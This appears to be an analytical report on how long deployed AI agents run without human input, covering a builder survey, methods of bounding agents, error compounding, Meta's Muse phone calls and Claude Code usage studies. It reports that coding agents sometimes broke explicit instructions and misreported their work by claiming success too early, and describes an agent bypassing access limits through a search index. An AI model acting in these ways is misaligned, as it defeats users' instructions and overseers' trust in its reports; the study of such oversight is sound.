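The insurance agent with three fixed subtasks, which Pan and colleagues label C01 to keep the company anonymous, prepares the requests that clinicians must submit to get a treatment approved. If the agent misreads a policy, no error message appears, so the only quick check is the nurse who reads the file. Otherwise, the company finds out when it loses money or a patient's approval is late, and by then the agent may have made the same mistake in many other cases.

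The agent C16 diagnoses faults in computer systems and leaves engineers to fix them. It reads data from different layers of a system and writes a report with a proposed plan. It sends simple subtasks to smaller, cheaper models and harder reasoning to more powerful ones. Because it can't change the live system, it could read logs for hours without breaking anything, although a wrong diagnosis would still waste an engineer's time during an outage.

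C09 is the only one of the 20 systems whose builders allow open-ended exploration. It moves code to a new version of Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data across many machines. The agent rewrites the code and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that mirrors the real one, and the changes reach the company's code only after they pass automated checks. Because the workload is so large, the team saves money by running a fine-tuned open model on the company's own hardware. Feedback is fast and easy to get, since compile errors and failed tests show up within minutes, and the agent can fail and try again without risk to the live system. However, mistakes that the tests don't cover can still get through.

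C04 and C05 are voice agents, one for general communication services and one for the car industry. They have to answer at the speed of human conversation, and their builders named latency as their biggest challenge. If each model call took, say, one second, the caller would wait through five seconds of silence for five calls in a row. A voice agent also gets user input every time the caller speaks, and few tasks in a phone call need more than four steps between one remark and the next. Its builder could therefore truthfully report four steps or fewer without having set a limit.

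### Six ways to bound an agent

| Method | Teams reporting it (of 20) | Does it stop the agent after a number of steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task order | 16 | Only if the sequence itself is short |
| Read-only access | 6 | No |
| Sandbox | 3 | No, and it may allow longer runs |
| Restricted interface | 1 | No |
| The user's own permissions | 1 | No |
| Hard cap on steps or model calls | Common, but no count | Yes |

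Developers fix the order of tasks by writing an ordinary program that calls the model at set points, so the model can't skip a subtask or add another. Some teams also program each document search to happen at a particular point and in a particular document store, rather than letting the agent decide whether and where to search. Fixed steps make it easier to find the stage at which something went wrong, but they don't suit a case that needs a different order. Four teams allow more flexibility with a planning agent that breaks up each request and passes the parts to specialised agents.

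With read-only access, the agent's account has no permission to change anything. The restriction lies outside the model, so it holds even when the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it with a malicious document. It doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent can leak a customer's records without changing them. Of the 29 deployed systems in the survey with an answer on data handling, 20 retrieve confidential or sensitive data.

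A sandbox lets an agent act freely, but only on a copy. This works only where a realistic copy exists and someone can test the result before it leaves the sandbox. Code meets both conditions, but a negotiation with a supplier meets neither because nobody can reproduce the supplier's real reaction in advance.

One team restricted its agent's access to the live system by writing simplified functions that wrap its production tools and hide the internal details. One such function might let the agent restart a named service, whereas direct access would let it run any command.

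Another team tries to give the agent the same permissions as the employee using it. This has proved difficult because tools and documents can have conflicting permissions, which can let the agent get around the employee's access limits. For example, an employee is not allowed to open a salary file, but the company's search tool indexed it with an administrator's account. The agent could then find the salaries in the search results without opening the file.

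The simplest method is a hard cap, where the program around the model counts steps or model calls and stops the agent at the limit. Teams commonly use caps to keep response times down, and usually set them by rule of thumb. The limit can be high, since three teams reported tens of model calls within a single subtask, in some cases 40 to 50.

Most of these methods don't limit the number of steps, so the survey's 68% figure is a poor measure of how tightly builders restrict their agents. C16 has tight limits on what it can access and C09 has strict checks on its final output, so neither needs a low step limit to be safe.

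### The reasons the teams gave

Pan and colleagues give reliability, which they define as consistently correct behaviour over time, as the main reason builders keep runs short. As evidence, they cite a survey question in which 38% of respondents (11 of 29) ranked "core technical performance" first among five areas of concern. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the category also includes scalability, response speed and computing resources. The form also asked respondents to rank the areas by importance for further development, which is slightly different from asking what they find hardest. The sample is also small, and with 29 answers the 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 56%.

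In the survey, 74% of respondents (23 of 31) said they use people to check the quality of their agent's output. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that these agents "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick as many methods as they liked and didn't rank them. About half (16 of 31) ticked methods that use a model as the evaluator. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, so a team that did all its manual testing before launch could have ticked the box. The 74% figure therefore shows that most of these builders don't trust automated tests alone, but it doesn't establish that a person looks at most runs.

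Builders also worry about unpredictable planning. When an agent chooses its own steps, cost and waiting time can vary from one run to the next. Ordinary software tests are poorly suited to this because they rely on the same input producing the same output. Three teams struggled to fit their agents into their existing automated test pipelines. A cap on steps at least limits the cost of a bad run.

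Latency matters most for the voice agents. In the survey, only four of 27 respondents called it a critical obstacle to deployment, and 16 called it a marginal issue. To reduce latency, one interviewed team stored common types of request with ready-made actions. When a new request resembles an old one, the system carries out the stored action instead of using the model to work out a new one, which cuts the response time by orders of magnitude.

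Slow feedback may explain more than any of these reasons, though the teams didn't put it quite that way. To know whether an agent is as reliable after thirty steps as after eight, a team needs a set of test cases with known answers. One team spent months on its first 40 or so scenarios and six more getting to roughly 100. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no such test set and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between live versions. Without a test set, a team can't easily find the right limit, so a low one is a sensible guess. The team may not revisit that guess when a better model arrives, particularly as some teams found that new models broke workflows tuned to the old ones.

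### How errors compound

A long run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 95% reliable per step | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

A builder who wants nine runs in ten to succeed can allow two steps if each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten at 99% and about a hundred at 99.9%. So small improvements in the model could justify much longer runs. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said even 99% accurate models of physical environments can make small errors that compound when a system plans many steps ahead.

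Pan and colleagues report no error rates per step, so we can't conclude from their data that builders stop at ten steps because their agents are about 99% reliable per step. The teams that chose their caps by rule of thumb probably didn't calculate them from error rates.

If each step is 95% reliable, a stretch of five steps contains an error 22.6% of the time. If a person checks the work after every five steps and catches and repairs 90% of the faulty stretches, 2.3% of stretches remain faulty. A ten-step run has two such stretches, so it succeeds about 96% of the time, up from 60% with no check.

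| Run | No check | Check every five steps | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 95% reliable | 60% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 steps, 99% reliable | 37% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 steps, 95% reliable | 0.6% | 63% | 90% |

The last column assumes that a reviewer who sees the finished result also catches 90% of faulty runs and repairs everything wrong with them. If so, a single check at the end does at least as well as frequent ones. The assumption is far too generous for the bottom row, because a hundred steps at 95% contain five errors on average, and someone who spots one may well miss the other four. However, the comparison is fair for short runs or for results that are easy to test. It fits Pan and colleagues' observation that teams concentrate on verifying the final output and worry less about whether each action was right.

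Frequent checks make more sense when a mistake is hard to see in the finished product or impossible to undo. If an agent pays the wrong supplier at step six, a review at step ten comes too late. A check after five steps also saves work, because the agent has to redo only those five steps instead of the whole run.

Frequent checks take up people's time. A hundred-step run with a check every five steps needs 20 checks, or an hour of work at three minutes each. If a person could have done the whole job in an hour, the agent has saved no time. The agent also has to wait for each check, so a job that starts at midnight may get no further than step five before morning.

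Frequent checks can also make reviewers less careful. At 99% reliability, only about one of the 20 stretches contains an error, and few people would read the nineteenth error-free stretch as carefully as the first. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the chance of a successful run falls from 91% to 61%.

Some teams limit human review to selected outputs. Seven of the 20 use a model as a judge while the agent is in operation. The judge scores each final answer, and answers below a set level of confidence go to a human expert. People also check a fixed share of the rest, such as 5%, chosen at random. This sample matters because the judge and the agent may make the same mistake. If both misread an insurance clause, the judge will approve the error with high confidence, and only the random check can catch it.

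### Where the arithmetic fails

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose an agent handles 95% of tasks perfectly and gets every step wrong in the other 5%, perhaps because those tasks involve files in a language it can't read. Its average reliability per step is 95%, the same as in the table, but it succeeds on 95% of hundred-step tasks, while the formula predicts 0.6%. Real agents fall between this case and fully independent errors, so multiplying the average reliability per step usually underestimates how often long runs succeed.

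Dependence between steps can also make later steps less reliable. The record the agent reads grows with every step, and if a longer record makes the model more likely to overlook something, step 80 is less reliable than step 8. A builder who measured reliability on short runs would then overestimate the reliability of long ones.

Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 5% of steps but catches 80% of its errors before they do harm, only 1% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 0.6% to 37%. How often an agent can do this depends heavily on the job. C09 can spot a mistake when a test fails, whereas C01 gets no such signal when it misjudges a medical file. The same model could therefore suit long runs in one job and only short ones in another, so success rates measured by task length are a better guide than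 multiplying per-step success rates.

Some errors don't matter. An agent that searches the wrong folder before the right one loses only a few seconds.

### Human callers behind Meta's Muse

An agent can also fail without making a mistake, because somebody refuses to deal with it. Meta ran into this problem in 2026 with Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, shops and books travel. After launching Muse on September 8, Meta began letting users have it phone American businesses, for instance to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*, which draws on internal posts seen by Reuters, quotes one employee whose insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it heard that the caller was an AI.

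Meta responded in mid-September by turning on a "human concierge" for half of its employees, who could opt out. Muse could now pass a request to a trained contractor, who placed the call and dealt with the matter. A vice-president wrote that human callers had raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. She said only that the AI's own rate was lower, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap would also reflect more than the model's ability, since some of the failed calls ended when the business hung up.

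Employees objected, mostly over privacy. They feared that contractors would hear things users meant only for a machine, and some said Meta hadn't always told testers beforehand that a person would make the call, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*. One worried that people might conclude Meta's AI wasn't good enough to manage without humans, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. The vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson called the employees' response overwhelmingly positive. Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls made through its Muse AI* stresses that this was an internal test and that Meta was not secretly using contractors for all public calls.

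The Muse test shows that the 2025 survey's step counts can miss work done by people other than the user. Respondents reported how far an agent gets before it needs input from its user. An employee who asked Muse to book a table gave one instruction and later received a transcript and a summary. By that measure the run was fully autonomous, even if a contractor did all the talking. Usage logs that record only the user's messages would also miss the contractor's work.

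Like Meta, Google relied on human operators for Duplex, an earlier system that booked restaurants and appointments by phone. In 2019 figures cited by Shivam, a person started about a quarter of Duplex calls and had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI started, so people were involved in about 36% of all calls. Facebook, as Meta was then called, tested an assistant named M a decade ago, and media reports later estimated that people carried out around 70% of its tasks.

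Meta has since made AI calling available to paying Muse subscribers. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) describes a call in which the agent waited on hold at a Volvo dealership and got the information it needed, though the user who published the call works for Meta. In other areas, Meta restricts what Muse can do on its own. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports Meta's statement that Muse can't make a purchase or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate security agent checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted.

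## Claude Code sessions: minutes, actions and approvals

Builders can report how far an agent is able to go, but only usage logs show how far it went. Anthropic has published two studies of such logs for Claude Code. The first, from February 2026, covers how long the agent works and how people supervise it. The second, from June 2026, covers how much the agent does for each prompt and who makes the decisions. Other groups have collected their own Claude Code logs, and their data support most of Anthropic's basic counts, but not its claim that Claude stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

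### How long a turn lasts

In the February study, Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. At four turns per session, which is typical for Claude Code, someone who starts ten sessions a week would see a turn this long about twice a year.

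Many turns are small follow-ups, which is one reason the median is so low. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request to OpenAI's Codex. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour. The agent used no tools in about 40% of Codex turns, so those turns were probably just conversation.

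Anthropic reports that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release, so Anthropic suspects that users were also learning to trust the agent with bigger tasks. It takes this as one sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. This is plausible, but people who need a few weeks to discover what a new model can do would also smooth out a jump. Jellyfish Research did see a jump among its customers. Their 99.9th percentile held at around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, then spiked above 150 minutes during early use of Opus 4.7 before settling near 90. But the first people to try a new model are probably the heaviest users, which may explain the spike.

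The figure can also move because the user base changes, even if nobody changes their habits. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which is one of Anthropic's explanations for the decline. For example, if one in 1,000 turns by existing users lasts more than 45 minutes, and new users double the number of turns without any running that long, only one turn in 2,000 lasts more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile then falls, although existing users work as before. The user base was also growing in the autumn, so the rise among established users may have been steeper than the published one.

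Three other sets of logs allow a comparison:

| Source | Median | Upper range | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 45 seconds | Not given here | Not given here | 25 to 45 minutes |
| *SWE-chat*, Claude Code | 20 seconds | Under 90 seconds (90th) | Not given here | 55 minutes |
| *TraceLab*, Claude Code and Codex | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes (90th) | 44 minutes | Not given here |
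| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code | 1 minute | 8 minutes (95th) | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

The second row comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford collection of almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents. The developers work on public projects and had installed Entire.io, a tool that records their sessions and links them to the resulting code. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The third row comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which logged the everyday use of coding agents by 43 developers, including the researchers themselves. They used the agents mostly for research on computer systems.

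The medians are close for such different groups, but the long turns differ much more. The *TraceLab* developers' agents took more than 44 minutes on one request in a hundred, while Anthropic found turns of about that length only once in a thousand. A small group of specialists can therefore produce very long runs roughly ten times as often as the average user.

The Jellyfish figures need more caution. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software teams, counts in whole minutes and adds one, so a ten-second turn counts as a full minute. The median of one minute is therefore the lowest value the formula can produce. The measure also includes idle time, and Jellyfish sometimes describes the same numbers as turns and sometimes as whole sessions.

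Idle time is a problem for all of these figures, because an agent can spend most of a long turn waiting. In the *TraceLab* data, tools took up about 60% of the time between a request and its answer. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Sometimes the agent is waiting for a person, since Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and Zhu and colleagues count the wait for an answer as tool time.

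Jellyfish also concludes that long-running agents are more productive. The longest 0.1% of turns produce 0.404 commits each (a commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code), about 20 times the 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the longest turns last at least 94 minutes. If those below the 90th percentile average two minutes, which is a guess, the longest turns take at least 47 times as long and produce fewer commits per minute.

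### Ten actions per prompt

For its June study, Anthropic analysed sessions from about 235,000 people. In a typical session, the user and Claude go back and forth about four times. Claude takes about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command, and sometimes takes over 100.

This does not confirm the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of deployed agents took "ten or fewer" steps, because the two figures of ten are almost unrelated.

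| | "Ten or fewer" in the survey | "About ten" in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Steps an agent can take before it needs user input | Actions the agent took after a prompt |
| Type of figure | A threshold that 68% of systems stay within | An average over prompts |
| What it covers | 60 systems in many fields | One coding agent |

Even when the average is ten actions per prompt, most prompts can lead to far fewer. The *TraceLab* logs have a similar average, 10.8 tool calls per request, but a median of two. At least a quarter of requests lead to no tool calls, while the busiest tenth lead to 30 or more each and the busiest hundredth to 113 or more. These figures imply that the less busy half of requests accounts for at most 9% of all tool calls, and the busiest tenth for at least 35%.

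The correct survey answer for such an agent would have been "hundreds" or "no limit", even though its typical request needs two tool calls. An agent that always takes exactly ten actions would also average ten, but its builder would have answered "ten or fewer".

Users also give input when they approve actions. Under Claude Code's default settings, someone may send one prompt and then approve ten actions, which still counts as ten actions per prompt, so Anthropic's figure of ten cannot be read as ten unattended actions. In the survey's terms, that agent needs user input after every action and belongs under "four or fewer". With auto-approval on, the same agent on the same job could belong under "no limit".

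The average itself seems solid, since very different samples lead to nearly the same number:

| Source | Prompts per session | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | About 4 (typical) | About 10 |
| *SWE-chat*, all agents | About 13 | 8.7 |
| *TraceLab*, Claude Code and Codex | 9.2 (median 1) | 10.8 |
| *TraceDance*, Claude Code | 5.8 | 9.0 |

The figures for *SWE-chat* and the 9.0 for *TraceDance* come from dividing published totals or averages. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from records of real agent use, also shows that some messages sent to the model in the user's name don't come from the user, because the program around the model sends reminders and instructions the same way. In Claude Code, people wrote 5.8 of the average session's 7.8 incoming messages. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that also receives scheduled wake-up messages,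 they wrote only 3.3 of 10.7. OpenClaw therefore averages about two tool calls per prompt if every message counts as a prompt, but nearly seven if only messages written by people count.

*Codified Context* (2026), a smaller study, reports about six autonomous agent turns per human prompt across 283 sessions on a single software project. The unit is different, but the order of magnitude is the same.

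Anthropic's average also covers seven months in which the work changed. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while more people used Claude to run software, analyse data and write documents. The average can't show whether prompts led to more actions in April than in October.

### Novices and experts

Claude does more per prompt for people who know their subject. A typical prompt leads to about five actions and 600 words of output in sessions that Anthropic rates as novice, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when asking for a script that reconciles accounts.

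Claude assigned these ratings by reading the transcripts, based partly on how precisely people phrased their directions. This risks circularity, because a detailed request with several parts will tend to earn a higher rating and also take more actions to carry out, whoever wrote it.

Anthropic also compares sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, and finds that each step up the five-point scale goes with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, which would take a novice's five actions to about seven, compared with twelve in the raw data. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences in what people work on and when, or in which model they use. The smaller estimate may be too low, though, because experts may choose more ambitious tasks as a result of knowing what to ask for, and the comparison removes that part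 of the effect.

### Who decides what

Anthropic also had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

Suppose a shop owner asks for a page where customers can track their orders without logging in. Those requirements are the owner's planning decisions. Claude then chooses the files, the database query and the layout of the code. If it also decides to hide orders older than a year, it has made a planning decision that the owner may never notice.

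Claude tends to take more actions per turn when it makes more of the decisions. It takes about eight when users make over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions.

Every decision counts equally in these percentages, so choosing a variable name can count as much as choosing a database. The percentages also don't measure supervision. Someone who reads and approves every command still leaves most execution decisions to Claude, because Claude proposed the commands.

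The attribution also depends on how accurately Claude read the transcript. Anthropic could check some of Claude's classifications against automatic records. For example, over 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But there is no automatic record of who made a decision. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a low bar, and concedes that many sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. The counts of turns and actions are more trustworthy because they come from the structure of the logs.

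### From approving actions to interrupting them

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full auto-approval more often but also interrupt more often. In the February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

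Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but auto-approval itself may account for part of the rise in interruptions. When Claude asks for permission, a person can refuse a command they dislike. With auto-approval on, they can object during the run only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if people object no more often than before. The study doesn't report how often people refuse permission requests, which would help settle this.

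Longer runs also give users more chances to interrupt. The June figures for novices and experts allow a rough comparison per action, although expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the product. At five actions per turn, five interruptions per 100 turns is one per 100 actions. At twelve actions per turn, nine interruptions per 100 turns is 0.75 per 100 actions. Experienced users may therefore interrupt less often per action, even though they interrupt more often per turn.

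The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and published its results on February 18, 2026, so these users had to average about five sessions a day. People may come to trust the agent as they use it, as Anthropic believes. It may also be that people who are comfortable with auto-approval from the start use Claude Code more, and that those who find it nerve-racking drop out long before their 750th session. Following the same users over time would separate these explanations.

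Even among these very heavy users, more than half of sessions ran without full auto-approval. Anthropic also notes that newcomers tend to approve each action because of the default setting, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings later.

In other kinds of work, Anthropic expects that users may move away from approving every action more slowly, or in a different way, if checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

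Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own assessment. "Interventions" must include much more than interruptions, unless staff sessions are far longer than four turns. If 5% to 9% of turns are interrupted, a four-turn session has only 0.2 to 0.4 interruptions. The fall in interventions therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise in interruptions among the public.

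The fall is still encouraging, since staff got better results with less involvement. But the figure is an average per session, so it would also fall if people split their work into shorter sessions. Anthropic's employees also know the product better than almost anyone and had several months to get used to it, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the model alone.

### Who stops the agent more often

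The agent can also stop itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that the difference grows as tasks become more complex. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. These are the most common reasons on each side, as classified by Claude:

| Why Claude stops | Share | Why people interrupt | Share |
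|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They have enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
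| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many interruptions have nothing to do with a mistake. At least 14% come from people who got what they needed or who wanted to take the next step themselves, and another 5% from people who changed their minds. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, so the unlisted ones could change the balance. Claude also stops to ask for missing credentials and test results, which it often can't get without the user, however good its judgement is.

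In the *SWE-chat* data, by contrast, users interrupt Claude Code more often than it asks for clarification. It asks in about 3% of turns, while users interrupt in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the final code the agent writes. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stops in a much lower share of turns than in Anthropic's study.

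The most likely explanation is that the two studies count different things as questions. Baumann and colleagues illustrate stops of this kind with calls to the tool that shows the user a set of options. Their data contain 8,601 of these calls, or about four per 100 prompts, which is close to the 3% they report. If they counted only these calls, they missed every question that Claude wrote at the end of an ordinary reply, such as whether it should update the tests too. Anthropic had Claude read the surrounding conversation to work out why it had stopped, and this method can pick up both kinds of question.

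Some events could also go in either column. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it works out a proposal before it changes anything. In *SWE-chat*, 14.7% of interrupted turns end just as the agent leaves that mode, although leaving it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. In these cases the user has seen the plan and wants something else, which could count as an interruption or as a negative answer to a proposal. Moving these cases to the other column would bring both rates to roughly 3.8%. Whether the user or the agent itself stops the work more often therefore depends on definitions, and Anthropic's claim is weak evidence that the model knows when it needs help.

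### Corrections after the turn

Most objections come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues find that users object in about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something is broken. That is about ten times the rate of interruptions.

The pushback category is broad, since it includes people who change their minds halfway through a task. A small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human judgement on only 79% of 100 test prompts when choosing between pushback and no pushback. But even if a third of the prompts labelled as pushback were mislabelled, about 30% of all prompts would still contain pushback, over six times the interruption rate. Counting only approvals and interruptions therefore misses most of the steering that people do.

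People also correct the agent without telling it. In *SWE-chat*, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits, and most often the rest was lost because the developer left it out. The true share may be lower, because the data exclude sessions that developers abandon entirely. The reported share was 44.3% in the first data release, in April 2026. Better agents may explain some of the increase, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. As with Anthropic's turn lengths, it is hard to separate changes in the agents from changes in who uses them.

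*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people object to. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes where a developer corrected or resisted the agent, and found 16,118. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for instance by turning a small database change into a much larger one. In 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. The sample includes 5,785 sessions from the first release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies overlap.

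About 90% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of episodes, or about 1,500 cases, and they report that 91% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. That percentage doesn't measure how often agents fix their own mistakes, because the researchers counted a problem only if the developer objected to it. Any error that the agent repaired before anyone complained is missing from the data.

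Their sample also allows a rough comparison between products. The median session has five user messages in Claude Code, three in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and one in Codex. The Codex figure comes from only 517 sessions. A session with one message may be a job the agent finished alone, a quick question, or an attempt the developer gave up on, so the figure doesn't show that Codex needs less supervision.

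## How many agent actions and deployments involve a person

Most Claude Code users are programmers. Many companies instead build their own agents, which send requests to a model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Anthropic's February 2026 study also covered these agents, but it measured how many of their actions involve a person rather than how long they run. Several business surveys measure something similar for whole companies. People still seem to be involved in most agent work, though none of these sources gives a precise figure.

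### A million tool calls

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude label each one. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026.

| What Claude looked for | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person in the loop in some way | 73% |
| An irreversible action, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |
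| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |

With a sample this large, the sampling error on the 73% would be only about 0.1 percentage points if the calls were independent. The labels add much more uncertainty.

Claude used the developer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point to judge whether each call involved a person. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the customers' data, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it also found people where there were none. For example, if a shop's program sends every customer review to an agent that removes the abusive ones, Claude could mistake the reviewer for the agent's user, even though nobody is directing the agent.

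The 73% is an upper bound because Claude's errors mostly overestimate human involvement. If Claude was wrong about one in ten of the calls it labelled as involving a person, the true share is about 66%, and if it was wrong about one in five, about 58%. Anthropic writes in one footnote that Claude made this mistake "sometimes" and in another that it "often" overestimated human involvement, so a correction of this size is quite possible. The 73% is a tighter limit than the 80% that the second footnote gives as the upper bound on direct human oversight, because the 80% is the figure for safeguards, some of which don't need a person.

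The limit doesn't cover later review, which leaves no sign in the API traffic, so the share of actions that somebody eventually checks could be higher than 73%.

The share of actions that a person approves in advance is probably much lower. Someone who asks for a market report may count as "in the loop" for all forty searches that follow, even if they are away while the agent runs them.

The safeguard figure is similarly limited, because Claude can't detect every restriction a customer has built around the model. If both percentages are accurate, at least 53% of calls had both a person and a safeguard, at least 7% had a safeguard but no person, and at most 20% had neither.

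### Why calls are a poor guide to agents

Each model call arrives as a separate request, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same run. For example, the customer's program might shorten the record of the run halfway through, or start a helper agent with a new record. The researchers therefore analysed each call separately, so their data can't show how many steps an agent takes between human inputs.

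The 73% could come from different patterns of supervision. People might supervise 73 of every 100 runs from start to finish and leave the other 27 unsupervised, or they might follow every run for about the first three-quarters and then stop paying attention.

Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If one coding agent makes 200 calls in a run and twenty customer-service agents make five each, the coding agent accounts for 200 of the 300 calls and gets twice the weight of the other twenty combined.

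| Who has a person involved | Share of agents | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Only the twenty customer-service agents | 95% (20 of 21) | 33% (100 of 300) |
| Only the coding agent | 5% (1 of 21) | 67% (200 of 300) |

In the second row, a sample of calls would suggest that people are involved in most agent work, even though 20 of the 21 agents run without a person. The 92.5% from the builder survey by Pan and colleagues is instead a share of systems, so each system counts equally no matter how many calls it makes.

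Anthropic acknowledges that this gives too much weight to software engineering, where agents often edit files repeatedly. The "nearly 50%" is a share of activity, and the share of deployed agents that write software may be much smaller. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, therefore goes too far. About half of the calls were outside software engineering, even with a method that favours long coding runs, although no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

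The 73% is also a poor guide to any one of those other fields. If exactly half of the calls were for software engineering, the share of the rest that involved a person could be anywhere from 46%, if all of the software calls involved one, to 100%, if only 46% of the software calls did. A bank or hospital can't assume that its own agents are close to the average.

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible actions. The share of runs that include one would be much higher, because an agent may search, read and draft many times before it sends a single email. If runs averaged 25 calls and none had more than one irreversible action, 20% of runs would include one. If they averaged ten calls, 8% would.

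Some of these actions may have had no effect outside a test. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations.

### Less involvement in harder tasks

According to Anthropic, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks. The share with nobody involved was therefore about two and a half times as high on highly complex tasks (33% compared with 13%).

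Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step is impractical when a task has many of them, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who rely more on auto-approval in Claude Code. The first explanation is convincing, but the second is harder to assess because Anthropic couldn't measure how experienced the API's users were.

Testing may be another reason for the 20-point gap. The examples of complex tasks are writing a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, and autonomously finding ways to exploit software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Researchers often use tasks like these to evaluate models, usually with nobody present. The study doesn't separate tests from real use, so some of the gap may be unrelated to how companies supervise agents at work.

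Labelling errors could also make the gap look wider than it is. For example, moderating a customer's comment is a simple task in which Claude can mistake the customer for someone directing the agent. If 15% of the "person involved" labels were wrong on simple tasks and 5% on complex ones (both hypothetical rates), the true shares would be about 74% and 64%, and the gap would be half as wide as measured.

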